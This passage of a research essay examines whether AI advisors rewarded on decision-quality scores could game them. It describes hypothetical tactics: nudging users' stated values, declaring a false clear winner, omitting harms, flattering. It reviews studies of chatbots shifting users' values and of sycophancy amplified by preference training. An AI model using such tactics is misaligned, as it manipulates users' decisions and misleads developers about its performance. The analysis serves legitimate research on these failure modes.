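If shifting their values does make decisions feel easier for users, an advisor rewarded for both concordance and low decisional conflict could improve both scores by encouraging that shift. Someone whose weight on pay moves from 0.4 to 0.7 becomes concordant with job A, and may also find it easier to agree with "I feel sure about what to choose" on the Decisional Conflict Scale. The effect on the scale is an inference, because Carpenter and colleagues measured arousal and how difficult decisions felt, but did not use the scale.

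The drift may not last. Carpenter and colleagues cite earlier work in which ratings often returned to their original values within 20 minutes of the decision. A questionnaire at the end of a conversation could therefore record weights that the person would not give an hour later.

Stated values can also follow a choice. Hornsby and Love (2020), in *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*, asked people to choose between two political candidates on trivial grounds, such as a preference for cats or dogs. Participants were then more likely to agree with a political belief that their chosen candidate later revealed, whether it was traditionally left-wing or right-wing. Hornsby and Love also cite an experiment in which people picked holiday destinations without seeing what they were, so their choices could not have reflected an existing preference. Their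 later ratings still moved towards the destinations they had picked.

This matters when concordance is calculated from values collected after the decision. In the breast surgery survey described earlier, women rated their goals after the operation, and some may have come to value its results.

### Why the measure is easy to move

Researchers have no standard way of measuring concordance. Munro, Stacey and colleagues (*Choosing Treatments Congruent with Values*, 2015) reviewed 115 trials of decision aids and found only 18 that measured it. Eight used the Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice, which combines a person's knowledge, their attitude towards the option and what they did. Seven used a mixture of other methods, and three did not describe their method clearly.

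In the 11 trials with usable numbers, an average of 38.2% of people without an aid made a choice that fitted their values, compared with 49.5% of people with one. The rates without an aid ranged from 12.2% to 67%, which suggests they depend heavily on the decision and the method. Only 4 of the 18 trials found a statistically significant difference. Pooling the eight trials that shared a measure gave a risk ratio of 1.48 (confidence interval 1.01 to 2.16), while pooling three trials with other measures gave no significant effect. The 2024 Cochrane review described earlier has more trials and a larger estimate, but a developer would still have to pick a scoring rule, and the advisor would learn to satisfy that rule.

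Another difficulty is that people tend to say everything matters. Howard, Bansback and colleagues (2017), in *Recognizing difficult trade-offs*, surveyed 810 patients aged 50 and over in Canadian family practices about care near the end of life. The patients rated the importance of several values from 1 to 10. The median was 10 for being comfortable, having more time with family and not having their death prolonged, and 8 for living as long as possible. Ratings for being comfortable and living as long as possible had a very slight positive correlation (0.08), though one might expect people who care most about comfort to care less about living as long as possible.

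These ratings also barely predicted which treatment patients wanted. The correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.13 in size, and from only 0.11 to 0.29 when the researchers merged the five treatment options into three. Howard and colleagues conclude that patients may not recognise that they have to trade one value against another. Most of the patients were fairly healthy, so they may also not have thought much about the question yet.

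When ratings are near the ceiling, the predicted option depends on small differences between them. If the person with the two job offers rates both pay and free time at 10 out of 10, each gets a weight of 0.5 and the predicted option is job B. If a conversation leads them to lower the free-time rating to 7, the weight on pay becomes 10/17, or 0.59, and the predicted option becomes job A. Someone who still rates free time at 7 would hardly feel that their values had changed.

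A patient's choice can be as hard to determine as their values. *Effectiveness of an Intervention Supporting Shared Decision Making for Destination Therapy* (Allen, McIlvennan and colleagues, 2018) reports DECIDE-LVAD, a trial with 248 patients at six American hospitals. The patients had severe heart failure, could not have a transplant, and were considering a permanent implanted pump called a left ventricular assist device (LVAD). The pump can prolong life, but it requires major surgery and often leads to complications. The hospitals began with their usual patient education and switched, at randomly assigned times, to a pamphlet, a video and training for clinicians.

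One question asked patients to place their values on a scale from 1 (doing everything to live longer, even with major surgery and dependence on a machine) to 10 (living with whatever time they had left, without either). One month after enrolment, patients answered this question and reported their treatment decision in the same survey. The correlation between the two answers was 0.17 under usual education and 0.48 with the decision aid. The correlation between the same values answer and the treatment patients had received by six months was 0.27 under usual education and 0.26 with the aid.

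An advisor rewarded for concordance with reported choice would have looked like a clear success here, while one rewarded for concordance with treatment received would have earned no extra reward. The gap has several possible explanations. Medical teams judged 24% of patients in the decision-aid group ineligible for the pump, against 8% in the usual-education group, so patients did not always decide which treatment they received. Under usual education, 92% of those who answered said they had wanted the pump, which left little variation in reported choice for values to predict. Patients who state their values and recall their decision in one sitting may also make the two answers agree.

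The trial doesn't show that the aid changed anyone's values. Average scores moved slightly away from "do everything" in both groups over the first month, from 2.19 to 2.37 with usual education and from 2.98 to 3.33 with the aid. Most of the difference between the groups at one month was already there at the start. About a quarter of patients did not return the one-month survey.

### Telling users what their answers imply

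Values clarification exercises are meant to improve concordance honestly, by helping people work out what matters to them. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) reviewed randomized trials of 43 such exercises. In the 11 trials that counted choices conflicting with people's stated values, the exercises cut the share of such choices by 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 6). They also lowered decisional conflict slightly.

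Multicriteria decision analysis was the type that did best for concordance. The user rates how much each feature matters, and a model calculates how well each option fits those ratings, much as in the job example. A user who enters 0.4 for pay and 0.6 for free time learns that B scores 6.8 and A scores 5.4. The lung cancer prototype described earlier did not include this last step.

Witteman and colleagues suggest that the exercise has this advantage because it does nearly the same thing as the score. The exercise calculates which option matches the user's stated values and shows it to the user, and the score then checks whether the user chose that option. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. When the reviewers divided the trials by whether the exercise showed users the implications of their answers, they found no significant difference in concordance. But in the few trials that compared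 exercises directly, the exercises that showed users how the options fitted their answers did somewhat better, and users preferred them.

Showing users what their answers imply is useful if the answers are sound, because few people can weigh several features in their heads. But it also gives a lot of power to whoever influences the answers. If an advisor's questions nudge the weight on pay to 0.7, the calculation will favor job A, and the user will see what looks like a neutral result based on their own values, without the advisor having to recommend anything. The advisor can also influence the result by choosing which features to ask about. Witteman and colleagues warn that exercises with a fixed list may not let users add something that matters to them.

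Even well-meant exercises can change the values they measure. In a trial on prostate cancer screening that the review covers, men who chose between alternatives with different features became slightly less likely to name the risk of dying as the most important feature, while men who rated and ranked the features gave it more importance. Neither exercise changed how many men intended to be screened. In another trial, an open discussion about genetic testing for breast cancer risk led women to give more importance to the test's limitations and risks and less to its benefits, again without changing their intentions. The women may just have learned something about the test. Still, stated values changed in both trials while intended choices did not, and a system that could pick its own questions might learn to pick the ones that made the two match.

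Witteman and colleagues could not establish whether better concordance always reflected informed values, because some trials did not measure knowledge. Their main results also rely heavily on hypothetical decisions.

### Can a conversation with an AI move stated values?

Experiments by Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), reported in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, show that it can, at least for a short time. The researchers gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas that people had posted on Reddit. One, similar to the job example, was whether to take a better-paid, more senior post in another city or stay in a preferred city with a partner. For each dilemma, participants wrote advice to the person and then filled in a standard questionnaire about their own values.

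Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to about ten minutes. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The researchers instructed the chatbots to act as thinking partners, without recommending an action or advocating any values. Even so, compared with the readers, participants who chatted shifted toward personal values, such as achievement, relative to social ones by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). The difference had almost vanished by the third dilemma, which everyone tackled without AI.

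The shift came mostly from higher scores for values such as achievement and power, while participants' raw scores for concern for others changed little. Their opinions of the chatbot did not reliably predict how much their scores shifted, so a satisfaction rating would not have revealed the effect. People who chatted spent about four minutes longer on the dilemma than people who read, so the extra time to think, rather than the chatbot, might have caused the shift. The researchers did not score which action participants recommended, so it is unknown whether their advice fitted their shifted values better than their original ones.

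A chatbot that tries to persuade can have a longer-lasting effect. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings. It argued for leniency if a rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. When it argued for leniency, ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and were at 6.8 two weeks later. Among the 26 people whom it also pushed towards strictness, ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and were at 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings barely changed for acts paired with a neutral chat on other topics. Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likable and convincing.

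The size of this effect is hard to judge because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people repeat them. The control condition is an imperfect check on this drift because its acts started near the middle on average. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation, but an experiment in which the direction of the chatbot's push was random would be more convincing.

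Larger experiments have found a similar effect from writing help. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, who wrote about issues such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote while an AI offered autocomplete suggestions that favoured one side. Afterwards, participants' stated views had moved towards the AI's side by almost half a point on a five-point scale, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. This happened even to people who had accepted none of the suggestions. In the second experiment, with 1,097 people, the researchers also measured views beforehand (Dolan 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*), which makes it harder to attribute the result to differences between the groups.

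Suggestions may influence people partly by changing what they think about. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that topics an AI had suggested were more likely to appear in people's final essays, even after accounting for suggested text that people had accepted directly. An advisor that keeps bringing up salary could have the same effect on someone choosing a job, without saying anything false or telling them what to do.

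None of this shows that AI changes people's deep values. Rahman and colleagues distinguish the priorities active during a particular judgement from a person's broader hierarchy of values, which usually changes over years. Their participants were advising strangers, with nothing at stake for themselves. Teng and colleagues found longer-lasting changes, but these were in verdicts on particular acts, and participants' views on how severely to punish those acts changed much less consistently. The autocomplete experiments measured opinions on policy. No one in these studies trained a model to raise concordance or measured whether concordance rose.

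Even a temporary shift could raise the score, however, because people may choose and fill in the questionnaire while it lasts. Someone whose weight on pay rises to 0.7 during a conversation might accept job A that evening and return to 0.4 within a week. The developer would have recorded a match even though job A fits the person's usual priorities less well than the job they turned down.

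## Could an advisor lower decisional conflict by reassuring instead of informing?

An advisor can lower decisional conflict without changing a person's knowledge, priorities or choice, because the Decisional Conflict Scale measures only how people see their own decision. Raising concordance, by contrast, requires changing either the values a person states or the option they choose.

O'Connor, who developed the scale, expected information to account for much of the reduction in decisional conflict. On this theory, hard choices make people uncertain, and feeling uninformed, unsupported or unclear about their values makes them more uncertain. A decision aid can't remove the trade-off that makes a choice hard, but it can address these other causes of uncertainty. A lower score is then a good sign, as long as there is no easier way to lower it than informing people.

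### What reassurance could do to each subscale

The three uncertainty items are "I am clear about the best choice for me", "I feel sure about what to choose" and "This decision is easy for me to make". None of them refers to a fact about the options. An advisor that told the man with prostate cancer that surgery was clearly right for him might get him to agree with all three. Praise could do the same for the four effective-decision items, which cover whether the choice is informed, reflects what matters to the person, will last and satisfies them. Warmth and patience might help with the support items, although an advisor that pushed too hard could score worse on the item about choosing without pressure.

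People rate their own knowledge of the options, benefits and risks on the informed items, so reassurance may improve these scores too, although they look harder to move. Someone who has heard of two of the three options will agree that they know which options are available, and someone who has read a short list of side effects may not realise that it was incomplete.

Suppose a person starts by answering "neither agree nor disagree" to all 16 items, which gives a score of 50. Reassurance moves the ten uncertainty, support and effective-decision items to "agree" and leaves the six items on information and values unchanged. The score falls to 34, below the 37.5 that O'Connor associates with delay. If the ten answers move to "strongly agree" instead, the score falls to 19, below the usual lower cut-off of 25. An advisor that moved only the three information items to "strongly agree" would lower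 the score by just 9 points.

Aids written to inform people also seem to leave room for improvement on the uncertainty items. O'Connor's manual reports that when researchers compared one kind of decision support with another, scores on the informed subscale consistently differed, by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, while differences on the uncertainty subscale ranged from 0.06 to 0.3. Training an advisor to improve its scores further might therefore produce gains on the uncertainty items.

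The closest evidence on whether reassurance changes people's answers comes from research on how doctors talk to patients. *Patient-centered consultations for persons with musculoskeletal conditions* distinguishes generic reassurance, such as telling someone not to worry, from cognitive reassurance, which works through explanation. In *Testing a Model of Consultation-based Reassurance and Back Pain Outcomes*, patients who reported more generic reassurance from their doctor felt better able to cope after the consultation. Three months later they had slightly less pain but no less disability. The study was observational, so the doctors may simply have reassured the patients who were likely to recover.

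*Possible alleviation of symptoms and side effects through clinicians' nocebo information* reports an experiment in which people watched videos of a consultation and imagined being the patient. Adding a promise of continuing support raised their trust, satisfaction and self-confidence but did not change their anxiety. It also led them to expect specific side effects to be less likely and less intense, even though the promise was not evidence about side effects. Lower expectations might benefit patients, because expecting a side effect can help bring it on, but they would also make a previously accurate picture of the risks less accurate. Neither study used the Decisional Conflict Scale.

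In *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?*, people who watched videos of doctors found the one who expressed more uncertainty slightly more worrying, though some of them said they would still rather be told. If this worry made people feel less sure of their decisions, a reward based on the conflict score would penalise candour, even with patients who preferred it.

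### Should a good decision feel certain?

Researchers have argued for years about whether a decision aid should try to lower conflict at all. In *Rethinking the objectives of decision aids*, Nelson, Han and colleagues (2007) called the goal "conceptually untenable" and proposed dropping it. Vickers took up their argument in 2017, writing that measuring an aid by decisional conflict assumes that conflict is bad for decisions, when thinking properly about outcomes and personal goals may increase it (quoted in Kaltoft, Nielsen and Dowie, 2018, *The Evaluation of Decision Support Tools Requires a Measure of Decision Quality*). For example, a man might find the choice easy until he learns that surgery often causes leakage.

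In *Comment on: Decisional Conflict, Regret, and the Burden of Rational Decision Making*, Misra-Hebert and Kattan (2017) replied that conflict has a place in rational decisions but should be "a temporary state that eventually leads to certainty about the final choice". They thought this certainty could come from a doctor's clear recommendation or from the patient's own careful thought.

The reply is right that people eventually have to act, and someone who never settles on a treatment may end up with the worst of the options. But a person can settle on a choice without being certain that it is the best one. A man can book the operation, intend to go through with it and still think that radiotherapy would have been about as good. He would agree with "I expect to stick with my decision" and disagree with "I am clear about the best choice for me", and the second answer would worsen the score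 of the advisor that had helped him see this.

Published scores also make it hard to check whether conflict is temporary. *Decisional Conflict Scale Use over 20 Years*, a review of studies that used the scale, found that most did not report when in the decision they measured conflict. The timing matters because a score of 40 could be healthy on the day of diagnosis but worrying the day before surgery. An AI developer would also have to choose when to measure conflict, and the easiest time is the end of the conversation, when some people should still be thinking.

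Kaltoft and colleagues focus on near-ties, where two options are about equally good for a person even after full consideration of the evidence and their preferences. They argue that judging aids by the conflict scale in these cases encourages "false clarity", meaning that an aid scores better if it makes one option look clearly better. They consider this unethical whether an aid or a clinician does it, and do not accept therapeutic benefit as a justification.

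Suppose the person choosing between the two job offers in the previous section gives pay a weight of 5/9, so both jobs score 6.3. An honest advisor would tell them it is a tie, and they might well answer "disagree" to all three uncertainty items. An advisor that falsely declared job B the clear winner might move those answers to "agree", which would lower the total conflict score by 9.4 points. That would be a larger drop than the 7.2-point average for decision aids in the 42 trials pooled in the 2017 edition of the Cochrane review.

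In such cases, an advisor can reassure users truthfully by saying, "Both are good jobs, and you could reasonably take either." This may well comfort them, and it would probably help with the items on satisfaction and on sticking with the decision, but it gives them no reason to agree that one job is clearly best. A reward based on the full scale would therefore still favour an advisor that called one job the best, as long as users believed it.

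Kaltoft and colleagues reanalysed the 20 trials in the Cochrane review that reported all five subscales, to see whether the uncertainty items behave differently in practice. Uncertainty was the worst of the five scores in 18 trials among people who had used an aid, and in 12 among people who had received usual care. The aids lowered uncertainty in most trials, but in 5 of the 20 it was higher with the aid than without. In 3 of those 5, people with the aid still felt better informed.

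This pattern fits the idea that honest information can leave people less sure, but doesn't prove it. The reanalysis does not test whether the increases in uncertainty were larger than chance would produce, or measure whether those decisions were better. That uncertainty had the worst score of the five is also weak evidence of how much an aid changed it. Comparing it with the other scores is more informative. The uncertainty score averaged 46% above the mean of the other four subscales with an aid and 22% above it with usual care, which suggests the aids improved the other scores proportionally more. Kaltoft and colleagues also promote their own rival measure, though their reanalysis uses the Cochrane review's published data.

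Dropping the three uncertainty items would remove the most direct reward for false clarity, but Kaltoft and colleagues think this would still leave a flaw in how the scale combines its items. Adding up the answers makes sense if the items all measure symptoms of one underlying condition, but the researchers see decision quality as made up of distinct parts, in the way that pain and mobility are parts of quality of life. People may care about those parts to different degrees, yet the scale weights every item equally. For an advisor in training, a point gained because the choice feels easy can therefore offset a point lost because the user doubts they know the risks.

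### What high conflict predicts

Much of the evidence for the scale comes from what happens to people who score badly. Besides the regret and changes of mind described earlier, Sun found that people were 23 times more likely to delay their decision for each unit increase in the score. The unit is presumably one step on the older 1-to-5 scoring, equal to 25 points out of 100, since so large an effect from a single point would be implausible. O'Connor's manual also cites a study in which patients with more conflict were more likely to blame their doctor for a bad outcome, regardless of how much they knew, which suggests that the score measures something a knowledge test would miss.

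*More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict* (Becerra-Perez, Menear and colleagues, 2016) followed 258 patients at 17 Canadian family practices. The patients filled in the conflict scale right after seeing a doctor and answered questions about regret by phone two weeks later. Of those who scored 25 or more, 22% had moderate to strong regret, compared with 9% of those who scored lower. Conflict remained the strongest predictor of regret after the researchers adjusted for other characteristics of the patients and doctors.

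Measuring conflict first is an important strength of the Canadian study. In *Latent Profiles of Decision Regret and Associated Factors Among Patients*, cancer patients answered both questionnaires at the same time, after receiving a long-term device for access to their veins. The researchers warn that the two scales may partly measure the same thing. The conflict scale's item "I expect to stick with my decision" is close to the regret scale's item on making the same choice again. The two-week gap in the Canadian study reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the items still overlap.

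None of these studies tested whether lowering conflict reduces regret. A choice between two bad options could cause both conflict and regret, and reassurance would not improve the options. The aids in the 2024 Cochrane review improved parts of the conflict score but barely changed regret. The conflict score may therefore be useful for identifying who needs help without being a good thing to lower directly. Delay is also ambiguous, since some people delay to avoid the decision and others to ask another question.

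### Feeling informed without being informed

If people could judge their own knowledge accurately, the informed items would limit how much empty reassurance could lower decisional conflict scores. *How does feeling informed relate to being informed?* (2010) tested whether they can in a national telephone survey of 2,575 Americans aged 40 and over. All had made a decision about medication, cancer screening or elective surgery in the previous two years. They rated from 0 to 10 how informed they felt and then answered factual questions about that decision.

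Overall, 36% rated themselves 10 out of 10. People with higher knowledge scores were no more likely to do so (odds ratio 0.94, where 1 means no relationship; 95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.42). People who knew more tended to feel better informed about surgery (odds ratio 3.07) and less well informed about screening (0.58), but neither result quite reached statistical significance, so these differences are only suggestive.

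Trust in the doctor was associated with feeling extremely well informed for all three kinds of decision. This matters for an AI advisor because it could learn in training to gain trust without explaining anything. However, the survey can't show that trust caused the feeling. Respondents might also have known more when they made the decision, up to two years before, and forgotten it since.

A more recent survey, *Perceived versus actual understanding of combination therapies and biomarker-driven treatment* (Fricke, Garau and colleagues, 2026), collected 1,446 responses from cancer patients, survivors and carers across Europe. Of those asked, 70% felt they had received enough information about their treatment options. Among the 985 who also answered a question about combining treatments, 26% felt adequately informed but reported that their oncologist had never discussed a combination with them.

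Patients who felt informed were more likely to have had that discussion (Cramér's V = 0.27, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). Feeling informed was therefore some guide to what patients had been told, but Fricke and colleagues estimate that relying on it would misclassify about one patient in four. That may be an overestimate, since a combination would not have suited every patient and some may have forgotten the conversation. The sample was self-selected and 86% female.

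In the same survey, many more people could name a benefit of combination therapy but no harm (195) than a harm but no benefit (55). Someone who knows only the benefits of a treatment has less reason to feel torn about it. An advisor trained to lower conflict might therefore learn to leave out harms or mention them only briefly, without saying anything false.

Even researchers can blur the difference between what people know and what they think they know. *A culturally and linguistically tailored web-based decision aid for dementia care decision-making* reports that the share of family carers with "knowledge of care options" rose from 58% to 94% after they used the aid, and the share who understood the risks rose from 66% to 95%. These figures appear among the decisional conflict results and correspond to the scale's informed items, so they seem to be the carers' opinions of their own knowledge.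 The carers may well have learned a great deal, but these answers can't show it. A developer who read such results as test scores could conclude that a reassuring advisor had taught people well.

### When the scores come apart

Several trials of decision support show that low conflict, good knowledge and well-matched choices don't always go together, so it matters which of them a developer rewards.

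In the lung cancer experiment described earlier, Yılmaz and colleagues found that people who compared pairs of treatment profiles were more likely to prefer the treatment that fitted their values. Their odds were about 2.4 times those of people given no exercise. Yet their average conflict score was 24.6, against 20.2 without the exercise. That difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09), but there is no sign that the exercise made people feel more settled. They did not feel clearer about their values either.

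A developer who rewarded concordance would keep the exercise, but one who rewarded low conflict would have no reason to. Compared with doing no exercise, it seemed to increase conflict among people who considered themselves good with numbers and reduce it among those less confident with them. Yılmaz and colleagues suggest that participants may have felt they knew what mattered to them just because they had read about the options.

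The gain in concordance is somewhat uncertain. The researchers devised their measure after collecting the data, and they inferred people's values from the profile comparisons in one group but from a simple ranking in the others, so part of the gain could come from measuring values better. The choice was also hypothetical, and the coherence shifting described in the previous section may be weaker when nothing is at stake.

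In the pilot trial of the GPT-4 chatbot for genetic testing, decisional conflict scores differed by about 20 points, but knowledge scores hardly differed. The knowledge figures need a closer look because Tundealao and colleagues report inconsistent averages.

| Knowledge out of 10 | Before | After | Reported average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot group | 3.43 | 4.00 | 0.57 |
| Comparison group | 2.92 | 3.90 | 0.36 |
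| Everyone | 3.19 | 3.53 | 0.62 |

The overall average after the trial can't be lower than both groups' averages, and the overall average change can't be larger than both groups' changes. The comparison group's score rose by 0.98 according to the averages but by only 0.36 according to the reported change. Missing answers might explain this gap, since not everyone completed the follow-up, but they don't easily explain the other two discrepancies. By any of these figures, people gained less than one point out of ten and still answered only about 40% of the questions correctly.

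The trial therefore gives little reason to think that better knowledge of genetics lowered conflict. The reassuring test results could account for the difference, and some of the comparison group may still have been deciding. The researchers also measured conflict only after the intervention, and with 28 people the groups could have differed from the start. A developer who looked only at the conflict scores would count the 20-point difference as a success without knowing what caused it.

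Ordinary counselling by people can also bring conflict close to zero. In *Evaluation of a Decision Aid in Kidney Care Counseling for Older Adults*, Ozdemir, Choong and colleagues (2026) studied patients aged 70 and over with kidney failure at two hospitals in Singapore. The patients could have dialysis or conservative management, which treats symptoms without dialysis. For people over 75, dialysis offers little extra survival and often means more time in hospital. The hospitals' usual educational materials left out conservative management. They compared two kinds of dialysis and a transplant, which patients of this age can rarely have.

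Among patients who received the usual counselling, the average decisional conflict score fell from 56.6 to 9.9. It fell from 43.5 to 9.4 in another group, whose counselling included a decision aid that described conservative management as well as dialysis, estimated each patient's survival and included a values exercise. After adjustment for the groups' different starting scores and other characteristics, the aid made no difference to patients' total score.

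The aid did seem to make patients less sure. In the adjusted analysis, they scored 6.5 points worse on the uncertainty subscale than patients with usual counselling. Ozdemir and colleagues suggest that having a real alternative to dialysis gave them more to think about. This result depends on the adjustment, because the unadjusted difference was in the opposite direction, though not statistically significant. Family carers, who were younger and more educated than the patients, had slightly lower total conflict with the aid.

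Counsellors probably told patients about conservative management even though the usual materials did not mention it. The share of patients who were aware of it rose by 69 percentage points after usual counselling, compared with 83 points with the aid. The study was also small and not randomised. Only 23 patients used the aid, and the study recruited them more than a year after the usual-care group.

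Patients who had used the aid were, however, less likely to start dialysis within six months, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.21, although the confidence interval was wide (0.04 to 0.99). If the reward were 100 minus the conflict score, the usual counselling would have scored 90.1 and counselling with the aid 90.6. Training an advisor on that reward would have done almost nothing to encourage the fuller explanation of conservative management that may have changed what some patients chose.

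## Does rewarding satisfaction teach an advisor to flatter?

Developers already train AI systems on users' ratings, so most of the evidence about rewarding satisfaction comes from these systems, and the argument depends less on clinical trials. The main concern is sycophancy. If people are more satisfied with an advisor that tells them what they want to hear, training on satisfaction could teach an advisor to do that.

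### Errors, plans and praise

Suppose the person with the two job offers tells an advisor they will take job A because it has the better pension, but it doesn't. Researchers call it sycophancy if the advisor agrees about the pension, ignores the error and calls job A a great decision, or praises the person's careful thinking without commenting on either job.

In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 studied open agreement with checkable errors, like the one about the pension. Only 30 studied open agreement with opinions and preferences, and 12 studied praise for the user's abilities or character. We can infer little about one form from results for another. Gemini was the most sycophantic model on a benchmark of how models respond when users dispute facts, but the least sycophantic on a benchmark of validation in open-ended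 advice. Ye and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers could turn agreement and praise up or down separately inside a model.

Endorsing the user's plan is probably the kind of flattery that matters most in personal advice, because it directly affects what the person does next and there is usually no answer key to check it against. An advisor could get full marks on a factual test by accurately describing the side effects of surgery and radiotherapy to every man with prostate cancer, and still tell each one that the treatment he leans towards is right for him.

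The advisor could also endorse a plan without saying so, for example by dwelling on the side effects of the other treatment. Ye and colleagues asked 106 researchers to rate behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to 3 (highly sycophantic). Subtle ways of siding with a user's position averaged 1.20, about the same as open agreement at 1.13. Subtle ways of pleasing the user as a person, such as a deferential tone, averaged only 0.14. An advisor that leaves out a criticism to spare someone's feelings might therefore pass as merely polite.

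### How a mild preference becomes a habit

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues provided much of the early evidence that human ratings encourage sycophancy. They had GPT-4 label how the replies in 15,000 pairs differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then used these labels to predict which reply in each pair crowdworkers had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors. The preference was mild, since no single feature changed a reply's chances of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Workers also tended to favour more truthful replies.

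Sharma and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions to test whether Anthropic's reward model for training Claude 2 had learned this preference. It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was demanding because the researchers had used a similar reward model to pick each agreeing reply from 4,096 attempts.

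The evidence on whether training then made the model more sycophantic was mixed. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly repeated users' mistakes and tailored its feedback to what they liked. But it was already somewhat sycophantic before this stage. When the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from another model, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured went down.

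Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when each result should occur. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the best-known form of preference-based training.) Suppose a user is mistaken about something, and a fraction $p$ of the model's replies agree with them before training. Training reweights the replies by their reward $r$, as in the earlier example with three replies, here using the factor $e^{\beta r}$, so a larger $\beta$ means harder optimisation. The share of agreeing replies changes by

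$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ among agreeing replies, $m_0$ is the average among correcting ones, and $Z$ is the average over all replies. Agreement becomes more common if $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$, and less common if it is smaller.

An example with invented numbers shows how much raters' mild preference for agreement can change a model. Suppose the model agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time, and raters prefer an agreeing reply to a correcting one in 60 out of 100 comparisons. If all agreeing replies earn one reward and all correcting replies earn another, lower one, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $1.5^{\beta}$. The model then agrees 27% of the time when $\beta$ is 1, 65% when it is 5 and 94% when it is 10.

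The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when a model almost always gives the same answer to a question, so training changes that answer little. Training can have the most effect on questions where the model's answers vary, which probably include many questions about what someone should do with their life.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions on which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of questions. Picking the highest-scoring of many replies then made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. The same training process can therefore teach a model to correct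 people if the ratings reward correction.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people reward agreement most when they rate answers to their own questions, because they may hold the mistaken belief that the answer agrees with. If so, the problem would affect satisfaction scores, which always come from the person who asked.

### Do raters really prefer agreement?

Newer evidence suggests that the preference for agreement is weaker than commonly thought. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophancy only if the user's claim calls for correction or qualification. The study used a language model to grade how far replies agreed with users in three human preference datasets.

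| Collection | Preferred reply more agreeable | Preferred reply less agreeable | Gap when the user was wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

In the remaining comparisons, the two replies were equally agreeable. The raters often preferred agreement most strongly when the user was right, which made much of that preference reasonable.

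The last column matters most for personal advice. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people comparing replies to their own questions, while HH-RLHF used crowdworkers who judged replies as if they had written the requests. The large gap in Chatbot Arena fits Shapira's conjecture about people who rate answers to their own questions, but it doesn't test the conjecture, because the collections also differ in their raters, topics and instructions. The overall gap in Chatbot Arena was also wider for high-stakes claims (16.3 points) than for low-stakes ones (7.8), though in HH-RLHF it was narrower for high-stakes claims.

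Rubrics, which some developers use instead of human raters, can also teach a model sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded replies that "validate their views". They then trained a small Llama model for 1,000 steps on each rubric, and on an opposite rubric for comparison. For all 20 values, the model agreed inappropriately more often after training on the rubric that emphasised the value than after training on its opposite. The average gap grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 3.0 at step 1,000, and reached 6.0 for supportiveness.

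These effects are small, and the researchers had chosen values that seemed likely to cause the problem. Values chosen at random sometimes increased sycophancy and sometimes reduced it. Still, a developer could easily end up with a similar rubric by asking a model to grade how well an advisor supports its users, which is one of the things the Decisional Conflict Scale measures.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed the human preferences but did not train a model on them, as the experiments in the next section did.

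### What flattering advice does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how AI models endorse users' actions, the form of sycophancy that matters most here. They first tested 11 leading models. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. The models also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful actions, such as lying or forging a signature. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so far more often.

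The team then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy, in points.

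| Experiment | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the advice | Likelihood of returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the tone (804 people) | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
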